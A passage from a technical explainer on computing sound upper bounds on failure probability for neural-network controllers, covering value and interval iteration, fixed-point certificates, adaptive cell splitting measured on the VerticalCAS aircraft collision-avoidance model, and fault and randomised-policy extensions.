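In Katz and colleagues' fixed partition, each cell's value applies to every path through that cell, and one calculation gives a bound for every starting cell. However, the partition has to cover states the system may never visit, and the analysis rounds each landing region up to whole cells. After each step it treats the system as if it could be anywhere in the cell where it landed, so the rounding error builds up over time.

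Bacci and Parker work forwards from the boxes of initial states and divide each box into smaller boxes according to the controller's action. For each smaller box and each outcome, their algorithm computes one new box that contains all the next states. This box becomes a state of the MDP without being rounded to a grid, so the adversary chooses only which of the smaller boxes the system is in. The algorithm stops following a path when the path reaches the horizon or a box that overlaps the failure set. It then computes the maximum probability of failure on the MDP.

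In the slippery world, the pit covers the square between 4 and 6 on both axes. Suppose the agent can start anywhere in the box $[3.2,3.6]\times[4.2,4.6]$, to the left of the pit, and the controller again outputs "up" there and in the neighbouring area. Each of the four possible moves shifts the whole box by one unit, so the box never straddles an edge of the pit. The earlier calculation for the point (3.5, 4.5) therefore applies to all of the infinitely many starting points in the box at once, and the two-step bound of 0.17 is the exact probability for each of them.

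Suppose a fixed partition uses unit squares with edges at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and so on. Part of the starting box then falls in the cell $[3.5,4.5]\times[4.5,5.5]$, which has the value 1 because it overlaps the pit. This makes the bound for the whole box 1, although no starting point in it has a failure probability above 0.17. Smaller or better-placed cells would tighten the bound.

The drawback of unfolding is that the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the horizon. With nine outcomes per second, as in the aircraft model, a single starting box leads to as many as $9^7$ (about 4.8 million) boxes after seven seconds and more than $10^{38}$ after forty, even if the controller never changes its action within a box. Some boxes coincide or overlap, but usually not enough to make a forty-second horizon feasible. Bacci and Parker's experiments had two outcomes per action and at most seven steps,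 which gives at most $2^7=128$ boxes at the last step before any splitting by action. Unfolding therefore suits short horizons and a small set of initial states, while a fixed partition suits long horizons in a state space with few dimensions.

### When the calculation can stop

With a finite horizon, the program applies the update $k$ times and stops. Apart from rounding errors, $V_k$ is then the exact maximum for the MDP. The countdown in the aircraft model has the same effect, because the cells at 0 seconds have fixed values, those at 1 second depend only on the cells at 0 seconds, and so on up to 40 seconds. One pass through the cells in this order gives every cell its final value.

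In the slippery world, the agent can wander indefinitely, so the values may keep changing. The usual method, value iteration, starts from $V_0$ and repeats the update until the values settle. Katz and colleagues' algorithm does this "until convergence". Since $V_0$ is 0 everywhere outside the failure cells, the values approach the maximum from below. Stopping early leaves them too low, so the result may no longer be an upper bound on the risk.

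Most programs stop when a round changes no value by more than a small tolerance. *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) shows how badly this can fail. In one version of its example, the states are numbered 0 to 20 and the system starts in state 10. A fair coin toss moves it to 9 or 11. After that, each toss either moves it one state further in the same direction or sends it back to state 10. The system stops when it reaches 0 or 20, and by symmetry the probability of ending at 0 is 1/2.

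Value iteration for reaching 0 gives state 1 the value 1/2 in the first round, state 2 the value 1/4 in the second, and so on. In the tenth round, the only change is that state 10 rises from 0 to 1/1024. This change is less than 0.001, so a program with that tolerance stops and returns 0.000977 instead of 0.5. PRISM, a widely used program for analysing MDPs, did this and indicated that the iteration had converged. With a stopping test based on relative change, it ran for 780 rounds and returned 0.198.

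Baier, Klein and colleagues, in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, looked for the problem in ordinary models by comparing PRISM's results with exact or more reliable ones on 294 combinations of a model and a property. With a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ on absolute changes, 67 results were off by more than $10^{-6}$, but only two by more than $10^{-3}$. Large errors are uncommon, but they are not confined to artificial examples. In a simplified model of an error handler, value iteration gave a probability of 0.329 where the reliable method gave 0.687, so a safety certificate based on the lower figure would have understated the risk by more than half.

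### Interval iteration

Haddad and Monmege solve this by running the calculation twice, once from below and once from above. The sequence from above starts with the value 1 for every cell, except those from which the system can never reach the failure set, which receive 0. Each round can only lower these values, and they never fall below the true maximum because a higher input to the update never produces a lower output. The maximum therefore lies between the two sequences, and the program stops when the gap is smaller than the chosen tolerance. In the example with 21 states, this took 10,548 rounds and gave an interval from 0.4995 to 0.5005.

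The sequence from above gives a sound bound on the failure probability after every round, so a user who runs out of time can still use the latest one. The sequence from below shows how much further the bound could fall.

However, the sequence from above can get stuck. In a cell two units wide in the slippery world, each of the four moves takes some state back into the cell, so the adversary can choose the cell itself as the landing cell every time. If the cell's value is 1, this choice returns 1 again, and the bound never improves. Yet an adversary who keeps the agent in the cell forever never gets it into the pit, so the true maximum comes only from choices that can leave the cell.

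The same happens with any end component, a group of cells in which the adversary can keep the system forever and move it from any cell to any other. Haddad and Monmege find the largest end components in polynomial time by examining only which transitions are possible. They merge each into a single state and delete the choices that never leave it. If a component has no way out and contains no failure, its value is 0. After this step, both sequences converge to the same values.

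Suppose the wide cell has one remaining choice, which returns to the cell with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a neighbouring cell with the value 0.13. Starting from 1, the updates give 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · 0.13 = 0.913, then 0.835, and eventually converge to 0.13. The wide cell takes on the neighbouring cell's full value because the adversary repeats the choice until the system leaves. Merging makes the calculation converge, but it does not remove the overapproximation caused by using such a large cell.

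Haddad and Monmege also prove a limit on the number of rounds. Let $\eta$ be the smallest positive transition probability, and let $I$ be a number of steps within which the system has some chance of reaching a final state, whatever the adversary does. The gap falls below $\varepsilon$ after at most

$$
I\left\lceil \frac{\log \varepsilon}{\log(1-\eta^{I})}\right\rceil
$$

rounds. In the 21-state example, $I=10$ and $\eta=1/2$, which gives about 71,000 rounds for $\varepsilon=0.001$, nearly seven times as many as the program needed. With $\eta=0.1$, as in the slippery world, the same $I$ gives about 690 billion. The formula proves that the calculation will end, but it says little about how long a particular one will take.

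### Checking a finished bound

A bound is easier to check than to compute. If a list $x$ assigns each cell a value between 0 and 1, and one round of the update raises none of these values, then each is a valid upper bound. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) uses this condition, $U(x)\le x$, as a certificate.

Another short induction proves this. The update gives every failure cell the value 1, so $x$ must also be 1 there, and therefore $V_0\le x$. If $V_{k-1}\le x$, then $V_k=U(V_{k-1})\le U(x)\le x$. No $V_k$ exceeds $x$, so neither does their limit. The check works even if the MDP contains end components, and regardless of how the list was produced. The faulty result of 0.000977 fails the check because further rounds would raise the values.

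*Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) uses this idea to find a bound. It runs ordinary value iteration from below, guesses an upper bound from the result, and tests the guess. If the test fails, it tries again, which may take many attempts on difficult models.

Certificates also guard against mistakes in the software. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the published pseudocode of a sound alternative to value iteration omits a detail that matters on only one of 78 benchmark models. Testing on a few examples would probably miss such an error. Computers also store probabilities with limited precision, so a long calculation may round an upper bound down. Kohlen and colleagues avoid this by rounding every operation in the safe direction. They verified their implementation, from the definition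 of an MDP down to the low-level code, with a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. The verified implementation runs about as fast as the established tools.

These checks apply only to the finite MDP. If an action set is missing an action, or the landing cells are missing a successor, the certificate will still pass because the checks use the incorrect MDP.

### Properties other than reaching a failure set

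Some safety requirements concern the order of events. Engineers often write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Katz and colleagues express a collision as "eventually $N$", where $N$ stands for a near mid-air collision. This formula already amounts to reaching a set of states.

Checking other properties requires some memory of earlier steps. Suppose a collision avoidance system must not reverse its advice more than once in an encounter. Whether a new reversal breaks this rule depends on whether there has been one before, which the state does not record. The analysis can add a counter with the values 0, 1 and 2 that rises with each reversal. Each cell then has three copies, one for each value, but the update remains the same. A violation occurs when the system reaches a cell whose counter is 2.

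For a general LTL formula, a small automaton replaces the counter and tracks how much of the formula the run has satisfied so far. If the formula concerns the whole infinite run, such as "the vehicle returns to its charging station again and again", the program first searches for end components in which the adversary can violate it forever. It then computes the maximum probability of reaching one of them. This makes the MDP larger, since every cell needs a copy for each state of the automaton.

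## Splitting cells to lower the bound, measured on aircraft collision avoidance

The worst-case update gives a valid bound for any partition of the state space, but the bound may be 1, which is uninformative. Katz and colleagues got this result in the first experiment they report on their aircraft networks. They reduced the bound to a few percent by splitting more cells during the calculation.

### The encounter model

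ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS are accepted international standards (Katz, Moss and colleagues, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, 2025). Some versions of ACAS X were still under development and not public in 2019, so Julian and Kochenderfer built VerticalCAS as an open substitute. VerticalCAS is simpler in that it takes a single state as exact, while ACAS X represents its uncertainty about the intruder with a set of weighted samples.

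| Quantity | Symbol | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the own aircraft | $h$ | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Own vertical rate | $v_{\text{own}}$ | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| Intruder's vertical rate | $v_{\text{int}}$ | −100 to 100 ft/s |
| Time until horizontal separation falls below 500 ft | $\tau$ | 0 to 40 s |
| Last advisory | | nine values |

The first four quantities are the inputs to the networks, and the last advisory determines which of the nine networks the controller uses. The networks approximate a table that balances a high penalty for a near mid-air collision (NMAC) against smaller penalties for alerts. The smaller penalties discourage disturbing the pilot unnecessarily, so the controller does not simply minimise the probability of a collision.

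The system issues one advisory per second. If $u_{\text{own}}$ and $u_{\text{int}}$ are the accelerations of the two aircraft during that second, the state changes as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h &\leftarrow h+v_{\text{int}}+\tfrac12u_{\text{int}}-v_{\text{own}}-\tfrac12u_{\text{own}},\\
v_{\text{own}} &\leftarrow v_{\text{own}}+u_{\text{own}},\qquad v_{\text{int}}\leftarrow v_{\text{int}}+u_{\text{int}},\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau-1 .
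\end{aligned}
$$

The intruder accelerates at $-g/8$, 0 or $g/8$ with equal probability. The table gives the own aircraft's three possible accelerations after each advisory, with upward accelerations positive.

| Last advisory | Accelerations and their probabilities |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 0 (34%), $-g/3$ (33%), $g/3$ (33%) |
| Do not climb; descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | $-g/3$ (50%), $-g/2$ (30%), $g/3$ (20%) |
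| Do not descend; climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | $g/3$ (50%), $g/2$ (30%), $-g/3$ (20%) |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or to 2,500 ft/min | $-g/2.5$ (50%), $-g/2$ (30%), $g/3$ (20%) |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or to 2,500 ft/min | $g/2.5$ (50%), $g/2$ (30%), $-g/3$ (20%) |

After any alert, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time. The model draws a new acceleration every second, independently of the previous one, so the probability of accelerating the wrong way for three seconds in a row is 0.8%. On average, an aircraft that has received a climb advisory accelerates upwards at $g/4$. A steady acceleration of $g/3$ would lift it by 100 ft in a little over four seconds, so an alert can come fairly late and still work if the pilot complies.

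The failure set consists of the states with $\tau=0$ and an altitude difference of less than 100 ft, so the bound concerns the moment when the aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer's set-based analysis continued past this moment, because an intruder flying in the same direction at the same speed could stay within 500 ft for a long time.

### Two sources of excess

The bound can exceed the true probability because the update assumes the worst action and the worst landing cells. Katz and colleagues call the excess from the worst action "policy overapproximation error" and the excess from the worst landing cells "worst-case transition error."

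The second error can be large even when the controller's behaviour is completely known. Suppose the intruder is above the own aircraft and the altitude difference shrinks by 1 ft every second, with no randomness and only one possible action. With 40 seconds to go, only differences below 140 ft lead to an NMAC.

Now suppose the cells are 250 ft tall, with edges at 100 ft, 350 ft, 600 ft and so on. After one second, the states in the cell from 350 to 600 ft lie between 349 and 599 ft. This range overlaps the next cell down by only 1 ft, but the update lets the adversary choose that cell as the landing cell for every state. One second later, the adversary can start from anywhere in the lower cell and move down another 250 ft. Over 40 seconds it can move 10,000 ft, which is more than the 8,000 ft that the model covers, while the real aircraft close by 40 ft. Every altitude difference above the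 own aircraft therefore gets a bound of 1.

With smaller cells, less error builds up. If the cells are 7.8 ft tall, the adversary gains at most 7.8 ft per second, or 312 ft in total. The bound is then 1 up to an altitude difference of about 412 ft and 0 above it. This is still looser than necessary, since the true limit is 140 ft, but the bound is 0 over most of the state space.

Adaptive verification splits a cell if the verifier finds several possible actions in it, which reduces only the first error. It leaves cells large where the controller always gives the same advisory, and the second error builds up fastest in these large cells.

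### When to split a cell

Katz and colleagues therefore continue to split cells while they compute the probabilities. They adapted the idea from Munos and Moore's work on state abstraction, which solves large MDPs by using fine resolution only where the values vary. In most of the aircraft model's state space, the probability of an NMAC is low whatever the controller does, so large cells there raise the bound only slightly.

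The first rule looks for differences between the landing cells. For each action in the cell's action set and each outcome, the program subtracts the lowest value in the landing region from the highest. The largest of these differences is the transition range:

$$
r_T(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}\ \max_i\left[\max_{c'\in L_i(c,a)}V(c')-\min_{c'\in L_i(c,a)}V(c')\right].
$$

If $r_T(c)$ exceeds a threshold and the cell is larger than a minimum size, the program splits the cell. Each part has smaller landing regions, which are likely to overlap fewer cells with very different values.

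For the slippery-world cell updated in the previous section, the values in the four landing regions range from 0.00 to 0.00, 0.03 to 0.13, 0.12 to 0.13 and 0.00 to 0.02. The transition range is the largest difference within a region, 0.13 − 0.03 = 0.10. A threshold of 0.05 would split this cell, but 0.5 would not.

In the example with the closing aircraft, the rule first applies with one second to go. The cell from 100 to 350 ft can lead to a failure cell with the value 1 or a safe cell with the value 0, so its transition range is 1 and the program halves it. The upper half can lead only to the safe cell, so it stays whole. The program keeps halving the lowest part until that part is 7.8 ft tall. The cells are therefore small only near the danger.

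The second rule checks whether it matters which action the controller takes. Let $Q(c,a)$ be the result of the update for one action $a$, before the maximum over actions:

$$
Q(c,a)=\sum_i p_i(a)\max_{c'\in L_i(c,a)}V(c'),\qquad
r_A(c)=\max_{a\in A_c}Q(c,a)-\min_{a\in A_c}Q(c,a).
$$

If the action range $r_A(c)$ exceeds its own threshold and the cell is not yet at the minimum size, the program splits the cell and runs the verifier on the parts. In the slippery world, "up" gave 0.028 and "right" gave 0.106, so the action range is 0.078 if the cell's action set contains both. With a threshold of 0.005, the program would split the cell, and it would no longer have to allow for "right" in any part where the verifier finds only "up". Far from the pit, the two results would be almost equal, so the program would not split the cell even though a decision boundary crosses it. Adaptive verification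 can't make this distinction because it runs before the program computes any probabilities.

For each cell, the program proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the landing cells and the transition range.
2. If the transition range calls for a split, split the cell and put the parts on the list of cells to process.
3. Otherwise, compute $Q(c,a)$ for each action and then the action range.
4. If the action range calls for a split, split the cell, verify the parts and put them on the list. If not, store the highest $Q(c,a)$ as the cell's value.

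Splitting keeps the bound sound, since the proof in the previous section holds for any partition. It also cannot raise the bound, because each part lies inside the original cell and so has no additional actions and no larger landing regions.

### What the thresholds control

The two ranges limit how much excess a single update can add. Take a state $s$ in cell $c$, and let $c_i$ be the cell in which it really lands under outcome $i$. The value of $c_i$ is at most $r_T(c)$ below the highest value in the landing region, and the result for the true action is at most $r_A(c)$ below the maximum over actions. Therefore

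$$
V_k(c)-P_k(s)\;\le\; r_T(c)+r_A(c)+\sum_i p_i\,\bigl[V_{k-1}(c_i)-P_{k-1}(s_i)\bigr],
$$

where $p_i$ are the outcome probabilities under the true action and $s_i$ are the true next states. The sum is the average excess that the update inherits from the next states, and the first two terms are what it may add.

If every cell with a single action had a transition range of at most 0.005, forty updates could add at most 40 · 0.005 = 0.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the limit would be 4, which is uninformative because probabilities cannot exceed 1. A long horizon therefore needs a threshold far below the error that might be acceptable for a single step. These limits are pessimistic because most cells have ranges well below the threshold. They are also not guaranteed, because the program stops splitting cells at the minimum size even if their ranges still exceed the threshold.

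### Results with a fixed intruder rate

Katz and colleagues first tested a smaller problem in which the intruder always descends at 90 ft/s. The remaining variables are the countdown, the last advisory and two continuous quantities, the altitude difference and the own aircraft's vertical rate. They chose 90 ft/s because most of the excess in their initial experiments occurred at high vertical rates.

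The first step is to find the action sets. The table shows how long adaptive verification took on one processor core with each splitting method. Informed split uses the network's outputs at the corners of a cell to decide where to cut. All split halves the cell along every dimension. The uniform partition uses cells of the minimum size everywhere.

| Partition | Fixed intruder rate | Full model |
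|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimated) |
| All split | 21.9 s | 2,500.3 s |
| Informed split | 5.5 s | 655.6 s |

Informed split was about four times as fast as all split in both versions, and an estimated 24 times as fast as a uniform partition of the full model. Katz and colleagues used it for all later experiments.

They then computed the bounds on five cores. The last column of the next table gives the highest bound among all cells with 40 seconds to go. A safe controller should have a low probability of an NMAC from all of these states, because it still has plenty of time to react.

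| Splitting during the calculation | Transition threshold | Action threshold | Cells | Time | Highest bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (adaptive verification only) | – | – | 340,000 | 157 s | 1.0 |
| Transition rule | 0.5 | – | 690,000 | 218 s | 1.0 |
| Transition rule | 0.1 | – | 2.3 million | 565 s | 0.372 |
| Transition rule | 0.005 | – | 8.9 million | 1,546 s | 0.0305 |
| Both rules | 0.005 | 0.005 | 12 million | 6,336 s | 0.0268 |

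The networks and the dynamics model are the same in every row, so the bound fell from 1.0 to 0.0268 entirely because the excess shrank. A designer could not have used the bound in the first row to judge whether the controller was safe.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the transition rule. At the lowest threshold, this rule needed 26 times as many cells and ten times as long as adaptive verification alone. The new cells form a dense band that runs upwards from the NMAC region, along the altitudes where an intruder descending at 90 ft/s is most dangerous. These are about 90 ft above the own aircraft for every second left, for example 900 ft with ten seconds left. At a threshold of 0.5, the program splits only cells very close to the end of the countdown, and the excess still builds up over the remaining seconds. Lower thresholds extend the band to earlier times.

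The action rule lowered the bound by another 12% but made the calculation take four times as long. Katz and colleagues suggest that adaptive verification had already reduced the first kind of excess, leaving little for the action rule to remove. They tested the rule only with the strictest transition threshold, so the experiment does not show how much it would lower the bound on its own.

A uniform partition at the minimum cell size would have had 236 million cells. The partition with both rules had about 5% as many.

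### Results on the full model

In the full model, the intruder's vertical rate also varies, and the calculation took about ten days on nine cores. To keep it manageable, Katz and colleagues gradually raised the action threshold while the program ran. The initial partition took eleven minutes on a single core of a faster processor, so finding the action sets was a small part of the work. A faster verifier would not have shortened the ten days much unless the later splits required a great many new calls to it.

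With 40 seconds to go, the highest bound across all vertical rates, altitude differences and last advisories in the model was 0.0605. Under the assumed dynamics, the probability of an NMAC is thus below 6.05% for any encounter in which the system has the full 40 seconds. The bound can be much higher if an intruder first appears with less time left, up to 1 for states already in the NMAC region.

In the worst cell, the intruder is between 656.25 and 664.06 ft below the own aircraft and descends at 77.34 to 78.13 ft/s, while the own aircraft descends at 99.22 to 100 ft/s. If neither changed its vertical rate, the own aircraft would pass through the intruder's altitude after about 30 seconds and be about 200 ft below it at the end of the countdown. The own aircraft's descent rate, about 6,000 ft/min, is at the edge of the range the model covers.

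For encounters with no alert in force at the start, Katz and colleagues also report the highest bound for three pairs of initial vertical rates:

| Own aircraft | Intruder | Highest bound at 40 s |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Level | 0.0473 |
| Climbing at 60 ft/s | Level | 0.0462 |
| Climbing at 60 ft/s | Climbing at 60 ft/s | 0.0437 |

The bound for level flight is not much lower than the worst one. In this model, both aircraft change their vertical rates at random even when no alert is in force, so their initial rates matter less as the 40 seconds pass. The bounds are still too high by an unknown amount, and Katz and colleagues expect that more computing power would tighten them.

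### Comparison with the table and with simulation

To judge how tight the bounds are, Katz and colleagues compared them with two estimates. For the first, they replaced the networks with the original lookup table and applied ordinary MDP model checking, using the same dynamics. The aircraft's state rarely falls exactly on a grid point of the table, so they interpolated the probabilities between points, which makes the result an estimate rather than an upper bound. For the second, they ran 1,000 random simulations of the networks from each of a set of starting states.

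All three methods gave high probabilities in the same parts of the state space, and the probabilities fell steeply as the time to go increased. In level flight, the bound was at least as high as both estimates at every time to go, and it stayed close to them. The bound's region of high probability was slightly larger than the one in the simulations, as expected from an overapproximation.

This is good evidence that the bound is not wildly loose, although only for a few slices of the state space. The simulations also have sampling error: if the true probability from a state is 3%, an estimate from 1,000 runs is typically off by about half a percentage point. The comparison with the table does not show whether the networks are less safe than the table they replace. The bound for the networks includes excess from large cells and the estimate for the table does not, so the bound would probably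 be higher even if the networks and the table always gave the same advisory.

At the start of the project, the method also revealed a bounds error in how Katz and colleagues generated the networks' policy. They say the error might otherwise have been easy to overlook.

### Growth with the number of inputs

In the worst case, the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of $d$ inputs is divided into $n$ intervals, a uniform partition has $n^d$ cells, and halving the cell width multiplies their number by $2^d$. In the full model's worst cell, the intruder's vertical rate spans 0.78 ft/s, which is 1/256 of its range. Adding this input to the smaller problem at that resolution would increase the number of uniform cells from 236 million to about 60 billion.

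Splitting cells only where it matters greatly reduces their number, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of controller inputs, $d$. The controller's decision boundaries are usually surfaces with $d-1$ dimensions. Even if the small cells lie only along these surfaces, halving their width multiplies their number by about $2^{d-1}$. The region where the probability of failure changes quickly can be thicker than a surface, which makes the reduction smaller.

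Adding even a second intruder to the aircraft model would require much more computation. It would add an altitude difference, a vertical rate and a countdown, which would multiply the number of uniform cells by about 21 million at the resolution of the worst cell. The operational versions of ACAS X are also much larger than VerticalCAS. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts their state spaces at up to four orders of magnitude above those of VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. The ten-day calculation is therefore not evidence that the method could handle the real system without further simplification.

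Splitting cells is infeasible for images for the same reason. In an example from the slides of Sydney Katz's thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis* (2023), a network steers an aircraft along a runway using a picture reduced to 128 pixels. Halving each pixel's range would produce $2^{128}$ cells, or more than $10^{38}$, and they would still be far too coarse to separate most pictures.

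Images pose a second problem, which more computing power would not solve. An engineer can state in advance which altitudes and speeds are plausible inputs to a controller, but most combinations of pixel values look nothing like what a camera would record. A partition of all possible images would consist almost entirely of these meaningless inputs, and the network's behaviour on them has no bearing on safety. Katz addresses both problems by training a second network to generate plausible images from a few quantities, such as the aircraft's position and heading, and verifying the two networks together.

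### Earlier model checking of the ACAS X table

Before anyone applied probabilistic model checking to the networks, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) used it in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* to study an early version of the ACAS X table. Their model also covers the last 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation, but it treats the pilot differently. In each second, the pilot starts to comply with probability 1/6 after a new climb or descent advisory and 1/5 after a strengthened one, so the average wait is about five or six seconds. Until the pilot complies, the aircraft's vertical rate changes at random.

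They replaced the continuous state space with a grid of points. When a state fell between grid points, they divided its probability among the surrounding points, giving larger shares to closer ones. The table determines the advisory at every point, so the closed loop becomes a finite Markov chain.

The model had 4.8 million states at the original resolution and 536 million at the finest uniform resolution that von Essen and Giannakopoulou list. PRISM could load a simplified version but could not analyse it, so they wrote their own program. Because of the countdown, the program keeps only one second's values at a time, which reduces the memory required to 2.5% of what it would otherwise be. It also computes transition probabilities when it needs them instead of storing them.

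The highest probability of an NMAC from any initial state was $6.92\cdot10^{-4}$. If the pilot always reacted immediately, it was $2.30\cdot10^{-8}$, about 30,000 times lower. Nearly all the risk in this model therefore comes from slow pilots, not from the table's choice of advisories.

The program can also list the most likely ways an NMAC occurs. In one case with an attentive pilot, the own aircraft climbs steeply from 1,000 ft below the intruder and would pass well above it, so the system gives no alert. The intruder then begins to climb, and the system orders a descent. At that moment the intruder's climb starts to slow, and the two aircraft end up 100 ft apart.

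In one part of the state space, the table gives no advisory even though an NMAC is imminent. With both aircraft in level flight and less than 100 ft apart vertically, this happens up to about 12 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation. Inspecting the table reveals this gap, but only the closed-loop calculation shows how likely the aircraft are to reach it. From the worst initial state, the probability was 0.3%.

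In *Probabilistic model checking of the next-generation airborne collision avoidance system* (2016), Genin, Schmidt and colleagues likewise combined ACAS X and a model of aircraft flight in a Markov chain. They computed the probabilities of NMACs and of undesirable sequences of advisories from every state, along with the most likely paths to these events. They then confirmed many of their observations in more detailed simulations of the full system.

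### Estimates for a table and bounds for a network

The probabilities for the table are two orders of magnitude lower than the bounds for the networks, but they are not comparable. In Katz and colleagues' model, the aircraft accelerates the wrong way in 20% of the seconds after an alert, which von Essen and Giannakopoulou's model does not include. Katz and colleagues' initial states also cover vertical rates up to 100 ft/s, compared with about 42 ft/s in the earlier work. When they applied their dynamics to their own table, they obtained probabilities similar to those of the networks. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the aircraft models rather than the use of networks.

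A grid of points also gives a different kind of result, an approximation whose error depends on the spacing of the points. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou measured this by evaluating the same table in several ways, averaging over a distribution of encounters designed to make a collision likely.

| Evaluation of the same table | Probability of an NMAC |
|---|---|
| Grid with 50 ft between altitudes | $4.85\cdot10^{-4}$ |
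| Grid with 10 ft between altitudes and finer vertical rates | $2.90\cdot10^{-4}$ |
| 38.8 million simulations without a grid | $2.48\cdot10^{-4}$ to $2.58\cdot10^{-4}$ (95% confidence) |

The coarser grid gave a result almost twice as high as that of the simulations. Coarse grids overestimated the risk in these experiments, but von Essen and Giannakopoulou note that they are not guaranteed to do so. Interpolation averages the values of neighbouring points, so it can miss a small dangerous region between them. Taking the worst landing cell, as Katz and colleagues do, rules this out but gives a higher figure.

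Networks made the change from points to cells necessary. A table stores a finite number of entries, and a fixed rule determines the action between them. If the rule is to use the nearest entry, the table directly gives the action for every region. A network has no such entries, so a verifier has to determine which actions are possible in a region. Given these action sets, the rest of the method does not depend on networks, so it would also give a sound bound for a table, which the earlier analyses of ACAS X did not provide.

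Another approach is to correct the network's errors so that the output matches the table. Christensen and colleagues combine each network with a lookup table that stores the right answer wherever the network gives a wrong one, and they call the combined system a Safety Net. In their best designs, the networks represent at least 97% of the data correctly and the lookup tables supply the rest. For VerticalCAS, this reduces the size of the system by more than a factor of ten. The networks alone achieve a much larger reduction, but the combined system always agrees with the original table on the grid.

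That agreement does not replace a failure bound. Christensen and colleagues check every grid point but not the states between them, where the network's advisory can still differ from the table's. Agreement with the table also does not show how safe the table is, which still has to be calculated using the dynamics.

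## Actuator faults, randomised policies and continuous noise

In the aircraft model, the randomness comes from how the two aircraft accelerate. Randomness in a closed loop can also come from faulty hardware, a controller that picks its actions at random, or continuous disturbances such as wind. The kind of MDP used so far can model faults, but randomised controllers and continuous disturbances usually require an interval MDP, which gives a range for each transition probability instead of an exact value.

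### Faults in carrying out an action

In MOSAIC, the algorithm by Bacci and Parker, all the randomness comes from the actuators, which are the motors and other parts that carry out the controller's commands. For each action the controller chooses, a fault model gives a probability distribution over the sequences of actions the actuators might execute. A motor that sometimes ignores a command executes the empty sequence with some probability, and a "sticky" motor sometimes executes the same action twice. The whole sequence takes place within one time step.

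The experiments use sticky actions that the motor executes twice with probability 0.2. If $E(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the motor executes action $a$ once in state $s$, the recursion for the failure probability outside the failure set becomes

$$
P_k(s)=0.8\,P_{k-1}\bigl(E(s,a)\bigr)+0.2\,P_{k-1}\bigl(E(E(s,a),a)\bigr),\qquad a=\pi(s).
$$

The program computes the box of possible next states from a box of states as before, then applies the same step to the resulting box to cover the second execution.

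Over seven steps, the probability that at least one action sticks is 79%, but the probability that all seven stick is 0.00128%. A set-based analysis would have to treat the second case like any other. The model assumes that faults in different steps are independent. To represent a motor that breaks and stays broken, a designer would have to add a state variable that records the breakage.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on a pendulum, which has two state variables, angle and angular velocity, and on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The pendulum's motor is too weak to lift the pole from some angles, so failure means tilting too far to recover. They trained the controllers, which have three layers of 64 units, with the faults present.

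With a horizon of seven steps, the MDP had up to about 160,000 states for the pendulum and 75,000 for the cart. The faults alone would produce at most 255 boxes per starting box, so almost all the states come from dividing boxes. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 for the cart.

MOSAIC refines the starting region by splitting parts whose bound exceeds a chosen threshold and rebuilding the branches of the MDP that begin there. After 50 such steps, the pendulum's MDP had grown to about 225,000 states. The bounds fell in many parts of the starting region, and the area with a bound of zero grew. For the cart, the bound was close to zero in large parts of the starting region.

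Bacci and Parker present these results as maps of the starting region instead of a single worst-case figure. An engineer could use these maps to decide from which states the controller may take over. However, the maps cover only seven steps, while the training episodes lasted up to 1,000. Bacci and Parker also did not compare the bounds with simulations, so it is unclear how loose the bounds are.

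### Controllers that draw their action at random

Many training algorithms produce a randomised policy, which chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$. Randomising can help when an opponent would exploit predictable behaviour or when a controller has to balance several goals. Bacci and Parker extended their method to such controllers in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022).

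The network still computes a score $z_a$ for each action. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$
\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{\,z_b-z_a}} .
$$

Exponentials are always positive, so every action has some chance of occurring in every state, and an action set would have to contain all of them. The adversary could then pick the worst action at every step, even if the network gave it a probability of one in a million. To get a useful failure bound, the verifier has to bound the probability of each action.

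The second form of the formula shows that an action's probability rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises. Suppose the verifier has proved that $l_b\le z_b\le u_b$ for every action $b$ throughout a cell. The probability of $a$ is then highest if its own score is at its upper limit and all the others are at their lower limits, and lowest in the opposite case:

$$
\frac{e^{l_a}}{e^{l_a}+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{u_b}}\;\le\;\pi(a\mid s)\;\le\;\frac{e^{u_a}}{e^{u_a}+\sum_{b\ne a}e^{l_b}} .
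$$

In the small network used earlier to explain verifiers, for example, the score for "up" lies between 3 and 6 over the cell $[2,4]\times[1,2]$, and the score for "right" lies between 1 and 4. If the controller draws its action by softmax, the probability of "up" is at least $e^3/(e^3+e^4)=0.269$ and at most $e^6/(e^6+e^1)=0.993$.

This interval is correct but very wide, because the formula combines scores from different states. The margin of "up" over "right", $2y-1$, is between 1 and 3 in this cell. Putting these values into the second form of the softmax gives the true range, 0.731 to 0.953. A verifier can bound such margins directly, but Bacci and Parker bound each score separately and split the cell if the resulting intervals are too wide.

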